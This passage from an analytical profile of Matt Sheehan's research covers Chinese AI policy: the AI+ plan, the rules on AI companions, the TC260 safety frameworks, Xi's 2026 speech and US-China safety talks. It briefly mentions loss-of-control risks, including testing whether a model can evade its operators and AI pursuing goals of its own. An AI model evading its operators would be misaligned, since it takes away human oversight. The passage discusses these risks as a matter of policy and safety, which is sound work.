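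They make no firm forecast for the period after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in early 2025. They report signs of tighter control. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly handed over their passports, and new rules required labels on AI-generated content from September. But the government was also pushing AI as a source of growth.

### The AI+ plan

On 26 August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy and society. Sheehan analysed it in his first newsletter post, *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* The plan calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. He asked several people whether these targets applied to the whole economy or only to the plan's six priority areas, and got different answers.

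He doesn't think the vagueness matters much, because such plans work by what he calls "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology is a priority. Local officials know that doing almost anything about it will help their careers, and investors rush in behind them. After the national AI plan of 2017, an economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI fund, and a mid-tier engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Many of these projects were wasteful, but Sheehan, who watched that campaign and the "Internet+" campaign of 2015 up close, believes both gave their industries a real push.

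This time he doubted there would be much of a response. Local governments were short of cash, with fiscal revenue down from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Investors remembered the crackdown. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while it rose sharply in the rest of the world. The work was also harder. A nail salon could join the Internet+ boom by taking orders and payments on WeChat, but a factory adopting intelligent robots has to rebuild part of its production process.

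Sheehan gives the other side at length. The cities with the most AI companies are also among the richest, and China's factories are close to the firms that build its robots. The plan gives officials political cover to experiment, and it may encourage judges to let companies train their models on copyrighted work. Still, he leans towards the sceptics. He says China might well spread AI through its economy faster than America over the next five to ten years, but for reasons other than the plan. This makes his forecast hard to check, since rapid adoption would not count against it.

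### The rule on AI companions

On 27 December 2025, the CAC released draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI, which imitates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe a significant expansion of Chinese regulation, from controlling content to preventing addiction and psychological harm. Chinese policy experts often cited an American lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her teenage son's suicidal thoughts. The draft would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to take breaks, and have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly mentioned self-harm.

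The draft's clause on training data was the biggest threat to companies. Existing standards let them train on a user's conversations unless the user opted out. The draft required them to get each user's separate consent first, which most people would presumably not give. Singer and Sheehan called the clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely".

They also pointed out that the definition could cover almost any chatbot, but thought the CAC was unlikely to apply it that broadly. A technical standard might specify which chatbots it covers. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the CAC's standards committee, had proposed that a conversation should count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, what it detects affects its answers, and it responds in a "structured empathetic style". A help-desk program that detected a customer's anger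 and changed its answers would meet the first two conditions, so its conversation would count as emotional even if its tone was cold.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, with the planning agency again signing second. Singer and Sheehan had been right on both points. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover only services that provide ongoing emotional interaction and explicitly exempt customer service, work assistants and general question-answering. Companies need separate consent only to train on sensitive personal information.

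The final rules did not soften every part of the draft. The draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's permission, but the final rules ban virtual partners and family members for them. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, had also foreseen a fight over consent. Ding predicted that the CAC would weaken the requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values" too, but Latham & Watkins still list compliance with those values among the requirements.

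The rules took effect on 15 July. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built. Some users mourned companions they had modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns, and smaller apps kept running. The rules largely let companies decide what counted as ongoing emotional interaction, and the biggest ones kept their general-purpose assistants.

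## What does he do now, and what does he say about China and AI safety?

Sheehan is now a senior fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's Asia Program and runs its China AI Initiative with Scott Singer. An August 2026 copy of his Carnegie profile calls the project the U.S.-China AI Initiative, but his current profile and the project's own page use the shorter name. The initiative's staff study China's robotics industry, AI rules and competition with the United States, and bring American and Chinese specialists together to talk.

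Singer, a fellow in Carnegie's technology programme, works on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. He organises "Track 2" dialogues, in which experts from the two countries meet without representing their governments. Besides the July 2025 paper on control and growth, he and Sheehan have written about AI companions and about an official Chinese list of AI risks. Sophie Zhuang, a research assistant in the Asia Program, worked with Sheehan on the follow-up study of Chinese researchers in America and on a November 2026 article about Chinese reactions to calls to slow AI development.

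Sheehan tries out less finished ideas in a Substack newsletter. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he describes how Chinese fears of unemployment caused by AI shot up over two years, until officials began to worry about the fear as well as the unemployment. He noticed the change partly through an exercise he runs in which American and Chinese policy specialists rank the risks of AI and compare their rankings. In a 2026 interview with Grace Shao, aiproem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, he said the Chinese side had ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024. A year later, some of the same people told him that thinking in China had changed. A couple of them pointed to events in Wuhan that he had missed at the time. A taxi company had published an open letter against driverless taxis, and a few days later one of Baidu's hit a pedestrian.

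### The 2024 article

In his 2019 book, Sheehan asked whether Americans should talk to China about AI safety but left the question open. He has worked almost exclusively on Chinese AI since 2017. He later wrote that for much of that time it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or officials shared the Western fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In August 2024, he argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that there was now "mounting evidence" that they did.

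Scientists were the first in China to warn about these risks. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He and his co-authors argued that if such a system could keep improving itself, the result would be catastrophic unless people took precautions. Gao is the only scientist to have led one of the Politburo's study sessions on AI. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Sheehan gives such statements a lot of weight because the Chinese government takes more advice from academics than from technology executives.

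Similar language then appeared in official documents. In September 2021, an expert committee at the science ministry called on developers to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the point in October 2023, and a few weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

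It is hard to tell what the party meant by this, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Sheehan concluded that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because the phrase appeared in a passage on emergencies and public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while AI-generated content came up in a different section. The commentaries that followed were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but an article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology". The position of the phrase is good evidence that the party was not talking about censorship, but weaker evidence that it was worried about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

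Sheehan also noted the limits of the other evidence. The Bletchley Declaration required nothing new of China, which had reason to sign anyway to keep its place in international talks. Chinese AI companies had published little safety research. China's leaders feared falling behind the United States at least as much as they feared AI's risks, and their advisers often repeated a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

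He said a Chinese equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes would be an especially strong signal. China soon got something like it, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the association "a pivotal moment" for the country's governance of advanced AI. As the title suggests, though, the initiative came from prominent experts, so the association is weaker evidence of the leadership's priorities than a new state agency would have been.

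### A list of thirty risks

In September 2025, two organisations under the CAC (the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre) released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It covers nearly thirty risks and pairs many of them with technical countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared it with the first edition from a year earlier.

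The new edition was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A flaw in one of them could spread to every product built on it, and criminals could retrain a model for their own purposes. The only remedy it proposed was stronger assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. It also had more on social risks, including lower demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots and the loss of people's ability to learn and do research for themselves.

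Two of the additions concern catastrophes. The first is the risk that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles, so developers should keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. The second is loss of control. To prevent it, people should keep the final say at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar who later proposed a test for emotional chatbots, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

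None of this was binding, but Sheehan and Singer took it seriously because TC260 tends to turn its frameworks into standards. Four months after the framework's first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI-generated content had since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer also considered whether the document was mainly diplomacy, since it came with an official English translation, but decided that its main audience was domestic. It was released during China's own cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week.

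That is persuasive about the audience, but it doesn't show that rules on weapons or loss of control will follow, because labelling is a form of control over content, which the CAC already cared about. The rules on AI companions are a better example, since the framework had mentioned emotional dependence on chatbots about three months before the CAC published its draft.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* instead presents the framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it was in no hurry to make new laws. According to the article, academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but with limited effect on policy. If so, Sheehan may have given the scientists' warnings too much weight in 2024.

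Another objection concerns the word *anquan*. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published two months before Framework 2.0, Alex Colville names Sheehan and Singer among the Western researchers who think Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Singer had cited a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville points out that ten of them also contributed to CAC standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". In one set of sample questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two replied only that the government was working hard to preserve minority cultures.

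Sheehan would accept most of this. He told aiproem that it was "very naive and incorrect" to read every *anquan* in a policy document as a reference to AI safety in the Western sense, and he and Singer wrote that China's binding rules still focused mainly on political content. He also conceded that China had no binding safeguards against catastrophic risks, and was "pretty confident" that its companies did far less safety testing than OpenAI or Anthropic. He disagrees with Colville mainly about how much the growing discussion of other risks matters. Sheehan finds it encouraging, and considers the lack of action normal for a country that is behind and expects others to run into the dangers first. By the same reasoning, China might not act until it has caught up.

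TC260 has continued in the same direction with the third edition, which it released on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the next cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether it gets beyond their control. The framework has a new appendix on AI agents, and it also calls innovation and development the "first priority".

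### Xi's speech

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time and gave his most detailed speech on AI to date. Sheehan published an English translation with 29 notes, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), and told readers to treat it as a first draft.

He had three main takeaways. Xi again presented China as the open partner that would help poorer countries build their own AI, in implicit contrast to the United States. Xi also repeated China's support for open-source models, but in a single line. Sheehan took this to mean that the policy had not changed, though he had expected a stronger endorsement if leaders were certain of keeping it. He was most struck by the end of the speech, where Xi quoted an old saying about adapting to circumstances and then called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

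Sheehan warned that Chinese officials use this phrase in several ways. When they spoke of "controllable" AI in the 2010s, they meant roughly that the Chinese state should control the technology it depended on. Explicit references to human control over AI began in the early 2020s. More recently, officials have also used the term when discussing industrial systems that go wrong, such as factory machinery run by AI. The closing line of Xi's speech could have any of these three meanings. Elsewhere in the speech, he used the standard phrase about keeping AI "always under human control", which is unambiguous and which Sheehan traced to the science ministry's 2021 document.

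He was more cautious still about Xi's call for "emergency response systems". China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content, along with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. Its main focus was not shutting down runaway AI, which is what the phrase suggests to readers worried about that risk.

Sheehan thought the speech would matter anyway, because officials and researchers can use Xi's words to win regulatory disputes and grants. People working on loss of control could now say that Xi had asked for their work, whatever exactly he meant. This fits the policy funnel, in which the leader sets a direction and others supply the details.

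### Safety in parallel

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (23 July 2026), Sheehan set out what he thought the dialogue could achieve. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two exchange information that helps both. He did not expect a binding agreement with real force. The two countries might compare ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better AI, so Sheehan suggested weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

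The talks would also let each side judge how well the other understood the risks. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a danger "very seriously", but Sheehan argues that detailed questions soon reveal whether someone has really worked on a problem. He admits that such work doesn't guarantee action. He would also keep export controls on chips out of the talks, because a country that improved safety only as a concession would do it half-heartedly.

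The proposal requires little of either government, which makes it easier to adopt but leaves the race between them largely intact. Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that this race was a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each country has reason to speed up for fear that the other will. However, he doubted that the first to build superintelligence would gain a permanent "decisive strategic advantage", because the nuclear security specialists he had talked to found the idea hard to accept. If they are right, coming second would be less disastrous than many in Washington believe, and slowing down would be less risky. Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel may not be enough if the technology advances too quickly.

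### Rejection or scepticism?

By then some American AI leaders wanted more than an exchange of test methods. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most advanced models. The Chinese press gave this some coverage, but China's government made no statement.

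On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that the United States could slow down only as much as its lead over authoritarian countries, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", allowed. To protect that lead, he called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. China's foreign ministry described the essay as "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". In a Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

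In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Sheehan and Zhuang dispute some observers' conclusion that China had rejected any cooperation on safety. They point out that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talked about China, and contained little about pacing. When someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the party, officials will always answer the attack. The idea of slowing down had not provoked the government in the summer, and its silence then supports this explanation but doesn't show that officials liked the idea.

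Sheehan and Zhuang found a good deal of scepticism among Chinese technologists and policy specialists, much like the reaction in the United States. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. People who think a slowdown is impractical might change their minds if someone found a way to verify it. Doubts about motives are harder to overcome, because Chinese experts who believe a slowdown is a scheme to hold their country back may turn down any version that an American company proposes.

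Sheehan and Zhuang also report that in conversations some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about advanced AI and an interest in pacing as one response. They write that the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing". The conversations are useful evidence that the interest exists, because people may well say things in private that they would not publish while state newspapers are attacking Amodei. But we can't infer from them how common the interest is, since Chinese experts who talk to American researchers about safety are probably more concerned than their colleagues and may also want to sound reasonable to foreigners. By Sheehan's own standard for dialogues, such talks can show how well people understand a risk but not whether their government will act.

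Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw even less interest, saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Gabriel Wagner said Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground than people assume, citing the third edition of the safety framework. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many Chinese people find warnings of doom remote and Western, and that they tend to trust the government to control the technology, if necessary by shutting it down and arresting those responsible.

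Lee (2026), writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, makes the most developed case in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Lee writes that Americans argue about safety and speed, whereas the main tension in China is between speed and the party's control over information, data and society. The best evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. This included the danger that a fake video of a senior leader might set off unrest. Chen called for stronger party leadership, closer monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not for a slowdown. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, also noted that the essay appeared just as Beijing was dismissing Amodei's essay.

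Lee accepts that some Chinese scientists and officials work on catastrophic risks, but thinks they have far less authority than the security and economic ministries. Chinese companies have more reason to fear punishment for a politically sensitive answer than a disaster years away. Much of this is compatible with what Sheehan and Zhuang found, because they mostly described a community of experts, while Lee described the institutions that hold power. Lee's evidence is better for predicting what Beijing will do in the near future. Xi and Trump agreed in Washington that September to continue their AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down.

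The official language has become stronger since then. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article did not call for a slowdown either, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

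Gao Wen, whose 2021 paper was one of Sheehan's earliest examples of Chinese concern, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because Sheehan had reported in 2024 that Gao, despite the paper's warnings, thought AGI was still a long way off.
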